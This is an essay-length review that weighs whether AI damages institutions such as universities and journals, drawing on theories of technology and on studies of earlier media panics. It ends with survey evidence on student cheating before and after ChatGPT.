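The historian Thomas Hughes, in his essay on "technological momentum" in *Does Technology Drive History?* (ed. Smith, 1994), argued that the balance between institutions and technology changes as a technology ages. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but a large, established one is harder to change because staff, equipment and investors depend on it. Hughes described a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the US government began during the First World War to supply power for making explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, and politicians then spent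 years looking for a use for it. If Hughes is right, universities and journals can influence AI more easily now than they will be able to later. Examples of people redirecting large, old systems as easily as new ones would suggest that he is wrong.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for technological determinism. Armies and companies that reject a powerful technology tend to lose to rivals that adopt it, so competition pushes societies along similar paths even when nobody wants the result. He argued that social choices can still matter a great deal on a smaller scale. The same mechanism could work among researchers. If universities hire by counting publications, a scientist might use a chatbot to keep up with colleagues while wishing everyone would stop. The mechanism would not apply here if researchers who refused to use AI did just as well in their careers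 as those who used it.

### Symptomatic technology

The claim that AI only reveals what was already broken resembles older claims about television. Williams (1974), in *The Technology and the Society*, lists nine things people might mean when they say that television has altered our world. In the first five, television itself causes the change, for example by displacing older media or altering how people perceive reality. In the other four, television matters because it serves a society or a human nature that other forces have already formed. One of these is that television exploited a passivity that "had always been latent in people". The Sarah Lawrence teacher who answered Hendrick makes a similar argument about chatbots, but the existing fault is neglect by universities rather than passivity in viewers.

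Williams calls the first group technological determinism and the second "symptomatic technology", because it treats technology as a symptom of some other change.

| | Technological determinism | Symptomatic technology |
|---|---|---|
| Where inventions come from | Research that follows its own course | Research that follows its own course, at the margin of society |
| Why they matter | Their properties create new ways of life | People use them for purposes that society already had |
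| If nobody had invented television | Certain social and cultural events would not have happened | People would still be manipulated or mindlessly entertained, in another way and "perhaps less powerfully" |
| The equivalent claim about AI | Chatbots broke coursework | Chatbots exposed coursework that was already failing |

The phrase "perhaps less powerfully" is a significant concession because it allows that viewers might have been less manipulated without television. If so, television amplified a harm rather than displacing one that would have been just as strong without it. People who call AI a symptom often leave open whether it also amplifies harm. Comparing similar universities could help answer that question. If dishonest work rose only where students had chatbots, it would be hard to maintain that AI was merely a symptom.

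Williams thought both sides made important points, but he rejected both views because they isolate technology from society. Both assume that inventions emerge from independent research and then either transform society or wait for society to use them. He argued that people look for a technology with purposes already in mind. Inventors were trying to develop television by about 1890, long before the first public services of the 1930s. Some of the necessary parts did not exist yet, and few people were investing in it. Electric power and the telegraph served industries and railways that were already organised, whereas television had no comparable customer. Progress sped up in the 1920s, when radio broadcasting offered a model. Williams concluded that a need attracts money fastest when it matches the priorities of those who make the decisions.

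Williams's account makes it harder to treat an institution's flaws and a new technology as separate causes. A university that buys an AI marking tool to save on staff wanted those savings before the tool existed, and the seller probably designed the tool to meet that demand. The wish to save money helps to explain both the neglected teaching and the software. But the account works less well for side effects, such as the fabricated references that chatbots have added to journals, which nobody built them to produce. The more of AI's damage is unintended, the stronger the case for the fifth meaning on Williams's list, in which television had consequences that nobody foresaw.

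### The dispute over AI and institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, come close to determinism about AI. *How AI Destroys Institutions* calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including courts, universities and the press. They base this on the "affordances" of AI, meaning the uses that its design encourages or discourages. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, explains that they worry less about misuse than about the damage they think AI does when it works as intended.

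Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways this happens. One is that AI erodes expertise, because people hand over tasks that used to keep them skilled. Staff lose practice and stop passing on what they know when AI is right, and somebody has to find and repair the mistake when it is wrong. More accurate AI would not answer the objection, since the institution suffers in both cases.

AI also removes the points in a decision at which people reflect, object and give reasons. If an AI filter decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn that the cost has gone up but not why, and so have little to argue against. Finally, AI isolates people by replacing contact with colleagues. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", or AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the recipients, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative and 42 per cent trusted the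 sender less.

Each of these mechanisms is plausible, but the evidence for them falls well short of showing that AI destroys institutions. The workslop study, for instance, measured what people thought of their colleagues, not whether their organisations worked any worse. *How AI Destroys Institutions* also describes legal academics reshaping a technology that was being pressed on them, though it wasn't generative AI. Legal database companies had offered law schools discounts on condition that they trained students to use their products, and legal academics responded by building free public databases.

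Later discussion has narrowed the claim. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praised the article but wanted "Generative" added to its title, because the criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible AI. The new title would leave out some of the article's targets, such as facial recognition. In the podcast *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the case for building AI tools for particular institutions instead of deploying general-purpose ones. If such tools worked well, the harm would come from how companies currently design and sell AI, which fits social shaping better than determinism. Hartzog and Silbey say that AI will harm institutions even in its best deployments. A counterexample would be an institution that relied on AI for years and kept its expertise, its open reasoning and its staff's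 trust as well as similar institutions that didn't use AI.

In a January 2026 response, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that Hartzog and Silbey implicitly compare AI with institutions as they ought to be (his abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). They admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman thinks they should have examined how fragile they were and where AI might help. He calls this the baseline question, though it also concerns the counterfactual.

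Whether AI seems to help or harm can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that 80 of 100 tenants facing eviction have no lawyer. A chatbot's advice could help those 80 even if a lawyer's would be better, but it could harm any of the other 20 who gave up their lawyers to use it. AI can still make a weak institution worse. Perlman expects the effects to vary with the institution and the use. Evidence that AI did similar damage in well-run and badly run institutions, whatever they used it for, would count against this view.

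The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell in April 2026, argues that people had stopped respecting institutional roles before AI arrived. In 2020, for example, New York Times reporters criticised the opinion editor, and the publisher gave in instead of telling them that another department was none of their business. Horwitz suggests that AI is "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". He also wonders whether AI is "simply expressing" what people already wanted.

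If AI is an accelerant, it adds harm by worsening a decline already under way. If it only expresses a change that was happening anyway, it adds nothing, and Horwitz's view becomes a version of symptomatic technology. His examples, a handful of episodes at prominent American institutions, are evidence of decline but not of how fast it would have happened without AI. The accelerant theory would be weakened if declining institutions continued to decline at their old rate after adopting AI, or if healthy ones suffered just as much.

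Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explicitly reject determinism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories' productivity until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors, which took decades. New AI methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect institutions to have the time and power to influence what AI does. Hartzog and Silbey quote the pair's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, with approval, so people can agree about AI's faults and still disagree about how much choice institutions have.

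Rapid progress in AI models does not refute this view, because the view is about how fast organisations change. Universities and journals are a harder test, because a student or an author can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without anyone's permission, while a new exam system or a new way of checking references may take years. Much of the damage could come from that difference in speed. If so, it should shrink as institutions catch up. Damage that persisted long after they had rebuilt their checks would suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to expect institutions to stay in control.

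## What studies of print, radio, television and the internet found

Older media each alarmed people when they were new, and they have existed long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston wrote that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Hardly anyone worries about radio dramas now. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, starts from Preston's article and argues that technology panics, or waves of public alarm that outpace the evidence, follow a four-stage cycle.

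The cycle begins when a new technology becomes popular, especially among children, and people connect it with a social trend that already worries them. Politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to guide them, so they repeat earlier research on other media. Before they have settled much, people become alarmed about a newer technology and the cycle restarts. In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring in restrictions on them. Teenagers' aggression remained a problem, and critics now blame it on video games and online videos. Orben adds that such panics can suit politicians, because comic books are easier to tackle than poverty or bad schools.

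Researchers start over with each new product because they are trying to settle a worry about that product, not build a general theory of media. They first treat the product as uniform and as affecting all children alike. They then find that the effect depends on the child and the content, and that causation can run both ways, since an anxious child may seek out a medium as well as become anxious by using it. When the next product arrives, they return to their original question. As early as 1951, one researcher complained that "we seem to go through the same stages".

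Orben's cycle explains why alarm is a poor guide to harm, but a premature fear can still turn out to be correct. The best evidence often came decades after the alarm. Much of it came from economists, who have been less forgetful than Orben's account suggests. Some of them studied television and then applied the same methods to the internet.

### Printed books

In 1545, the Swiss scholar Conrad Gesner complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books". In 1685, the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the growing number of books would make the coming centuries as barbarous as those after the fall of Rome. Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, quotes both men but finds the same complaint before printing. In 1255, Vincent of Beauvais gave "the multitude of books" as a reason for compiling an encyclopedia, and scholars of that century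 developed the alphabetical index to cope with the same problem.

Printing made this old problem worse. Book prices fell by 1.7 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, according to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), which reports research by Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold. At that rate, prices fall by about 82 per cent in a century. A French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century typically owned about 60 books, while Montesquieu, a magistrate in the early eighteenth century, owned more than 3,000. Readers and printers responded to the complaint by improving indexes and producing bibliographies, book reviews and larger encyclopedias, which may be part of the reason the barbarism that Baillet feared did not arrive.

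The printing press alone may not explain why Europeans felt overwhelmed. In *Undents, volvelles, and Didymus the Brazen-Gutted*, Alexander quotes a later book by Blair, which says that printing existed in China for centuries "without being considered a cause of abundance". The difference could be due to who paid for printing and what they wanted from it, but one comparison between two civilisations can't establish that.

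By the eighteenth century, the worry had moved from scholars with too many books to young people who read too many novels. History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* describes reports of an epidemic of "reading fever" or "reading mania", which critics associated with promiscuity and even suicide. They accused Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, published in 1774, of causing a wave of imitative suicides. Nobody can check whether suicides rose, because reliable figures for the period don't exist. The surviving evidence consists of individual reports, many from people who already disapproved of the book.

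A related fear about news reporting is much better supported. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 31 studies and found that the risk of suicide rose by 13 per cent after extensive reporting of a real suicide. In Vienna in the 1980s, suicides on the underground rose steeply while the press was reporting them and fell sharply once it stopped, according to the city's Complexity Science Hub. The drop followed a change in what editors printed, with no change in newspaper technology. A before-and-after comparison in one city is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the pooled result.

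Historians also disagree about why people came to trust print. In her 1979 book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the press itself made knowledge more dependable. Scribes added mistakes with every copy, whereas a printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies and correct errors in the next edition. Scholars could then build on each other's work instead of recovering scattered fragments of it. "Typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning," she wrote, as quoted by A Working Library.

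Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that Eisenstein had confused cause and effect. Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book* (2000) summarises his argument that print was not inherently authoritative or reliable, and that authors and printers had to make it so over time, often without success. Pirate printers, for example, made careless copies of Galileo's drawings of the moon. In London, the Stationers' Company, the printers' professional body and regulator, developed ways to give customers confidence in its members' work.

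Eisenstein's *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* (2002) and Johns's *How to Acknowledge a Revolution* (2002) continued the argument in the American Historical Review. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass writes that most specialists think Johns discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Stallybrass himself considers her main argument, that printing had revolutionary effects, even stronger than she proposed.

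Much of this dispute depends on the difference between identical copies and accurate ones. A press reproduces an error as faithfully as a truth, so Eisenstein could be right about fixity while Johns is right about trust. If the press were enough to create trust, readers should have come to trust print at about the same stage wherever presses spread. If Johns is right, trust should have depended more on guilds, licensing and copyright. His view also suggests that fabricated references put a journal's credibility at risk, because readers believe a printed citation on the assumption that somebody has checked it. Readers can go on believing citations after the checking has stopped.

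Print's effect on religion is easier to measure. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers may have chosen rich and literate cities that were open to reform anyway, so simply comparing cities with and without presses would be misleading. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, because closer cities tended to get presses earlier. If distance affected religion only through printing, religious differences that follow distance must come from the press, but that assumption is hard to verify because neighbouring cities also shared trade and politics.

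*Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015) looked instead at competition between printers. It examined more than 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe and found that one additional printing firm in a city just before the Reformation was associated with about 20 per cent more Protestant content. Lively cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, so the study also used changes in competition caused by the deaths of master printers, which occurred at chance times, and the result held. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) also linked the printing of business textbooks to the growth of cities.

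Competition among printers strongly predicted whether cities ruled by feudal lords would adopt Protestant laws, but the relationship was fairly weak in the self-governing "free cities". A city with a single printer usually gave that printer its official work. A printer who depended on the council had reason to avoid radical pamphlets, while a rival without official work had less reason to avoid them. The effect of the press therefore depended on who owned the presses and who their customers were, and Dittmar and Seabold conclude that technology alone did not drive the Reformation.

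### Radio

On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion partly as news bulletins. Newspapers reported a national panic. For his 1940 book *The Invasion from Mars*, the psychologist Hadley Cantril combined opinion polls with interviews of 135 people, most of whom he had chosen because the broadcast had upset them. He estimated that about 6 million people heard the play and that at least a million of them were frightened or disturbed.

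Socolow and Pooley (2013), in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic*, argue that almost nobody panicked. Snopes' *War of the Worlds* reports that only 2 per cent of the people questioned by the ratings firm C. E. Hooper that night were listening to Welles. Cantril's 6 million listeners would be nearly 5 per cent of the population, more than twice that share. He relied on a poll taken six weeks later. After so much publicity, some people may have remembered hearing a broadcast they had only read about, which would be a detection effect. Socolow and Pooley also object that he treated listeners who were merely disturbed or excited as having panicked.

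According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, staff at the Long Island Daily Press phoned 50 people during the evening and found that four were listening, none of them upset. Fifty calls can't rule out fear elsewhere, but they are better evidence than the wire stories, which the media scholar W. Joseph Campbell calls "almost entirely anecdotal".

Newspapers had a reason to exaggerate the panic. Technoccult's *War of the Worlds New York Times headline* (2013) quotes Socolow and Pooley's explanation that radio had taken advertising from newspapers during the Depression, and that publishers wanted to persuade advertisers and regulators that broadcasters were irresponsible. This motive is plausible but does not fit every newspaper, since some in Chicago, Salt Lake City and elsewhere reported that they found no local panic. Publishers that report on chatbots' mistakes today have a similar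 conflict of interest, because they compete with chatbots for readers.

Radio influenced its listeners in other settings. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, published by Maja Adena and colleagues in 2015, used the position and power of transmitters to estimate how well people in each district could receive broadcasts. Before 1933, the government controlled radio and broadcast news favourable to itself, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with better reception. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and gained control of the same stations. In the election five weeks later, radio helped the Nazis.

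Later broadcasts encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities, most effectively where antisemitism had been strong for centuries. Where it had been weak, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. People in 1930 could not have predicted what radio would do to German democracy by studying the technology, because the effect depended on who would control the stations and what listeners already believed.

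David Yanagizawa-Drott used a similar method in *Propaganda and Conflict*, a 2014 study of the Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the signal of a radio station that urged listeners to kill Tutsis, so some villages could receive it while others nearby could not. He attributed about 10 per cent of the violence to the station, though many of those killings also required the militias.

Radio also influenced voters in the United States. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), Tianyi Wang studied Father Charles Coughlin, a priest whose radio programme attracted tens of millions of listeners in the 1930s. One standard deviation of extra exposure to Coughlin's attacks on Franklin Roosevelt cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points. (A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread around their average.) Coughlin's weekly political programme was a better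 reason to fear radio than the single play that alarmed people in 1938.

### Television

Critics of television feared that it made young people violent and harmed their minds. According to Orben, an American government task force called television violence a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier research had found no increase in aggression. A 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned doctors not to play down television's effects just because there was no straightforward statistical proof.

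In 1948, the US Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing licences for new television stations while it worked out how to prevent interference. The freeze lasted until 1952, so some cities got television years before others for reasons that had little to do with their residents. This unintentionally made better evidence possible, because researchers could compare the cities using difference-in-differences.

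In the following invented example, television reaches one town in 1948 and another in 1953.

| Thefts per 1,000 people | 1947 | 1951 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early town (television from 1948) | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Late town (television from 1953) | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Between 1947 and 1951, thefts rise by 3 in the early town and by 1 in the late town, so television appears to add 2. Between 1951 and 1955, they rise by 1 in the early town and by 3 in the late town, so television again appears to add 2. Some other event in 1950 might explain the early town's rise, but it would be a strange coincidence if a different event had the same effect in the late town a few years later. The second comparison would understate television's effect on the late town if its effect on the early town were still growing after 1951, because the early town's increase is subtracted.

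Karen Hennigan and colleagues used this design with real cities in 1982, in *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States*. They found no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft. But larceny, which includes shoplifting, rose in 1951 in the cities that got television before the freeze and in 1955 in the cities that got it afterwards. The researchers suggested that poorer viewers resented the comfortable lives they saw on screen. The critics were therefore right to suspect an effect on crime, but probably wrong about which crimes and why. The study could not show how the more violent programmes of later decades affected viewers.

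In 2008, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* used the same delays to compare American pupils who took tests in 1965 and had grown up in places that got television at different times. Their best estimate was that each extra year of television before starting school raised a pupil's later scores by 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to just short of the 51st. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small harm, but it ruled out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per extra year of television.

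The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home or whose mothers had not finished high school. Television's effect seems to have depended on what a child would otherwise have been doing. It may have helped children who would have heard little English more than it helped children whose parents would have read aloud to them.

A newer study from Italy found worse effects from television. Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, reached different parts of the country at different times in the early 1980s and broadcast almost nothing but entertainment. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, published in 2019, Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, an effect that lasted for five elections. Those who had watched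 as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults. Neither this result nor the American one applies to television in general, because regulators and owners gave American children of the early 1950s and Italian children of the early 1980s different things to watch.

### The internet and social media

Between 1996 and 2016, political polarisation in the United States rose most among the groups least likely to be online. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro reported this in a 2017 paper, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, which combined eight measures, such as how much people disliked the other party. On all but one measure, polarisation rose more among people over 65 than among those under 40. Many people blame social media for the growing hostility between the parties, but if the internet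 were the main cause, polarisation should have grown fastest among young adults, who used it most.

This result makes it hard to argue that people's own use of social media caused most of the increase. Social media could still have affected older people indirectly, if television presenters and politicians became more extreme in response to it. Another cause, such as partisan cable news, might also have raised older people's hostility enough to hide an effect of the internet on the young.

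Evidence on broadband access points the other way. In *The Hostile Audience*, also from 2017, Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar used differences between state laws that made it easier or harder to lay cables, and found that more broadband increased hostility towards the other party. Both findings can be true, because the internet could have made some people more hostile while explaining only a small part of the trend.

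Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro later compared 12 wealthy democracies over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. Hostility between parties grew most in the United States, grew less in five other countries, and fell in the remaining six. All 12 countries had adopted the internet, so it can't have had the same effect everywhere. National differences in parties, news media or populations must have mattered, though 12 countries are too few to establish which.

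The evidence of harm is stronger for mental health. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college, which gave researchers another staggered arrival to study. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, published in 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that got Facebook earlier and later. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student about three percentiles. They estimated that this was about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job.

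The damage was greater among students who were more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus. That fits the explanation that Facebook hurt people by showing them their classmates' social lives. In 2004 the site had no news feed and few people used it on a phone, so the figure may not apply to social media now.

Experiments agree that leaving social media improves users' well-being. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid randomly chosen American users to leave Facebook for four weeks. The users' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, which Allcott and colleagues published in 2025, reported a much larger experiment.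 Six weeks away improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These experiments can't measure what a world without Facebook would be like, because one person leaving while friends stay is different from a whole college never joining.

Correlations can look even smaller. Future, an online magazine, quotes a summary of Orben's research in which technology use moves teenagers' well-being by less than half a per cent, about as much as eating potatoes. Such figures usually describe how much of the variation in well-being between teenagers is associated with differences in use. Half a per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. Lewontin's warning about variation applies here. If nearly all teenagers use similar apps for similar lengths of time, differences in use can explain little of the variation between them, even if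 the apps make all of them slightly unhappier.

### Using the same tests on AI

Comparing places that a technology reached at different times is the more convincing of the two tests, because people don't choose when a transmitter or a website reaches them. There are fewer chances to use this test on ChatGPT, because anyone in most countries could use it within days of its release. Researchers have to look for places where access changed later, such as universities that bought licences at different times or countries that blocked the software.

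Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass censorship. A local ban can therefore create a comparison that lasts only a few days, whereas a town without a television transmitter in 1950 stayed without one for years.

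Heavy and light users of AI are easier to find, because some courses rely on essays and others on supervised exams, and some academic fields took up chatbots sooner than others. But people usually choose how much they use AI. Students who use it a lot may have been struggling already, so their low marks may partly explain their AI use instead of resulting from it. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro reduced this problem by comparing age groups instead of individuals and measuring how each group changed over time.

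Neither test can detect harm that both groups suffer. Suppose AI lowers the value of a degree by 10 points at a university where students use it heavily, and by 4 points at one where they don't, because employers no longer trust any degree. Difference-in-differences gives 10 − 4, or 6, and misses the 4 points that both lost. It can also overstate harm. If students who want to cheat move from supervised courses to unsupervised ones, cheating falls in the first group and rises in the second, so the comparison counts the same students twice.

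Good evidence also took a long time to appear. Hennigan's study came out 34 years after the licence freeze began, and the study of Facebook's arrival came out 18 years after the event. Television's influence on Italian voters became measurable only when the children who had watched it were adults. ChatGPT had been available for four years in November 2026, so most of the evidence on AI describes its early effects.

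### Whether past false alarms count against this one

Some writers infer from this history that people should worry less about AI. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, call the alarm about generative AI a familiar "tech panic" and advise policymakers to pause new laws aimed at it until the hysteria fades. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), the think tank that published their article, cites past fears that record albums would make live shows redundant and that radio would destroy the record industry, neither of which came true. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes the more cautious claim that at least some concerns about AI may fade as people get used to it.

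If people panic about every new medium, whether or not it does harm, then a panic about AI is no evidence that AI is harmful. But it is no evidence that AI is harmless either. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of harm after seeing a panic = odds of harm beforehand × (chance of panic if harmful ÷ chance of panic if harmless)

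If people panic about every new medium, whether or not it does serious damage, their panic doesn't change the odds that it will. Suppose 10 earlier media all caused panics and 3 of them did serious damage. Judging only by this record, the best guess for the next one is a 30 per cent chance of serious damage, and learning that people are panicking about it leaves that chance at 30 per cent.

Some fears about new media were justified, so a list of those that came to nothing is not a fair sample of the record. Reports of suicides led to more suicides, radio propaganda helped the Nazis, and Facebook made students somewhat unhappier. Critics also missed some dangers altogether. When Gesner complained about the number of books, printers had already issued many editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual from 1487 that helped spread the persecution of supposed witches.

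The fading of a fear also doesn't prove that it was false. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Familiarity could have that effect whether or not the belief is true. Orben finds that old panics tend to end because concern shifts to a newer technology, not because research has settled the question. In other cases, a danger may have shrunk because people took it seriously, as Vienna's editors did. Anyone who cites such a case as a false alarm to argue that institutions need not respond to AI overlooks the response that reduced the earlier danger.

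AI might also differ from earlier media in ways that make studies of those media less useful. Books, radio and television delivered material that other people had made. A chatbot can do a student's assignment or write a scientist's paper, so the fear is partly about who did the work, which studies of television viewing do not address.

But people have made the same kind of argument before. In 1935, the director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio was worse than all earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". She was right that radio was different, since parents could keep out a bad book more easily than a broadcast, but this did not prove that radio harmed children. To be convincing, someone who claims that AI is different has to name the harm the difference should cause and a baseline for measuring it. For student cheating, surveys and disciplinary records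 from well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could provide that baseline.

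## Surveys and official records of student cheating

Most American students admitted to cheating long before they had chatbots. Donald McCabe, a researcher at Rutgers University, began surveying them in 1990. Of about 71,300 undergraduates who answered his surveys between 2002 and 2015, 39 per cent admitted cheating on tests and 62 per cent on written assignments, according to Jacksonville University's *Did you know?*. The International Center for Academic Integrity's *Facts & Statistics* reports that 95 per cent of the more than 70,000 high-school students McCabe surveyed admitted to cheating in some way, counting those who had only copied homework.

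McCabe asked students about particular acts instead of whether they cheated. Christensen Hughes and McCabe (2006), in *Academic Misconduct within Higher Education in Canada*, gave students at 11 institutions a list of 25 acts, such as using crib notes in a test, and asked how often they had done each one and how serious it was. Students and staff often disagreed about seriousness. For example, 79 per cent of undergraduates, but only 27 per cent of faculty, thought that working together on an assignment when the instructor had asked for individual work was trivial cheating or not cheating at all.

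Surveys that ask about a longer or vaguer list of behaviours produce higher totals. In *An Empirical Examination of Undergraduate Academic Dishonesty*, McClough and Heinfeldt (2023) cite their own earlier survey, in which 94.2 per cent of undergraduates admitted to cheating, unauthorised help or related behaviour. Response rates are also low, and in Canada only between 5 and 25 per cent of those invited took part. McCabe's figures therefore can't show exactly how many students cheated, but they show that cheating was common.

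### How the pandemic changed the baseline

Cheating seems to have increased sharply in 2020, when universities moved their exams online. *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams* (Newton and Essex, 2023) combined 19 studies covering 4,672 university students. Before the pandemic, 29.9 per cent admitted to cheating in online exams, compared with 54.7 per cent during it. The earlier students were mostly Americans studying business, while the later ones came from many countries and subjects, so the two groups are not closely comparable. But one of the studies asked the same students about both periods and found a similar increase, from 28.4 to 58.4 per cent. Students most often said they cheated because they had the opportunity.

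An experiment in 2014–15 supports the pre-pandemic figure without relying on self-reports. Researchers set up a website containing the questions from an online exam, with a button that offered to show the answers, and recorded which test-takers clicked it. They also checked the written answers for copying, and estimated that about 30 per cent of test-takers had cheated.

Requests to Chegg, a website where subscribers pay for answers to homework questions, are another measure that doesn't depend on students' honesty. Lancaster and Cotarlan (2021), in *Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website*, counted the questions posted each day in five science and engineering subjects. From September to March, students posted 12.68 per cent more in 2019–20 than in the previous year. From April to August, after teaching had moved online, they posted 196.25 per cent more. If requests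 had kept growing at the earlier rate, students would have posted about 62 per cent fewer questions between April and August 2020. Some of the extra questions were probably ordinary homework from students who could no longer ask a teacher in person. But Lancaster and Cotarlan found exam-style questions, and showed that students could get answers before an exam ended.

Many universities kept the online exams. *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 雷科技, reports that Newton sent freedom of information requests to every UK university in 2024 and found that 78 per cent set remote online exams but only 10 per cent supervised them online. Using 2019 as the baseline would therefore attribute to AI some of the damage done by unsupervised exams. Using 2021 could miss damage from AI, because cheating might have fallen without it as some exams returned to the exam hall.

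### Surveys from before and after ChatGPT

The best surveys for this purpose come from American high schools. Victor Lee and colleagues had anonymous answers from students at three schools before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), they reported that cheating had stayed "relatively stable", although changes varied by type of cheating. Chen, Lee and colleagues later surveyed 4,354 students at six schools, about a year and a half after the release. In *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), they again concluded that AI had not altered the pattern.

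Like McCabe, these researchers ask about specific acts, such as copying material word for word. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Denise Pope, who worked on the second study, said that for years some 60 to 70 per cent of students had reported at least one such act in the previous month. In 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower.

These results are evidence against a sudden wave of cheating by students who had never cheated before. But the two studies share researchers, so they are not independent, and nine schools can't represent the whole country. The studies also provide little evidence about universities, where students write more of their work unsupervised and a single essay can count for much of a grade.

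Pope co-founded Challenge Success, a school reform charity that has published later results. Its *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares three rounds of surveys, the first with 13,524 students in early 2024 and the last with 6,499 in autumn 2025. Most kinds of cheating held steady. Students became less likely to work together when told not to and slightly less likely to copy each other's homework, while their unauthorised use of AI rose a little. This looks like displaced harm, with chatbots replacing help from friends. But the comparison starts more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it misses any earlier jump, and some of the change could come from differences between the schools in each round.

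McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 54 per cent had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and 10 per cent did all or most of their schoolwork that way. 59 per cent said that students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often.

Pew's 59 per cent figure measures teenagers' perceptions of cheating, not how many students cheat. If five students in a class of 30 regularly cheat with chatbots and everyone knows it, all 30 could truthfully tell Pew that it happens often. The question also has no baseline, since nobody could have asked it before chatbots existed. Teenagers might have said much the same about copying homework in 2015.

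### How a stable percentage can hide more cheating

Surveys usually measure prevalence, the share of students who have cheated at least once. This share can stay the same even if those students cheat more or less often. Suppose 65 of 100 students each cheat twice a month. If a chatbot makes cheating so easy that the same 65 students each cheat six times a month, prevalence is still 65 per cent, but the number of dishonest assignments rises from 130 to 390 a month.

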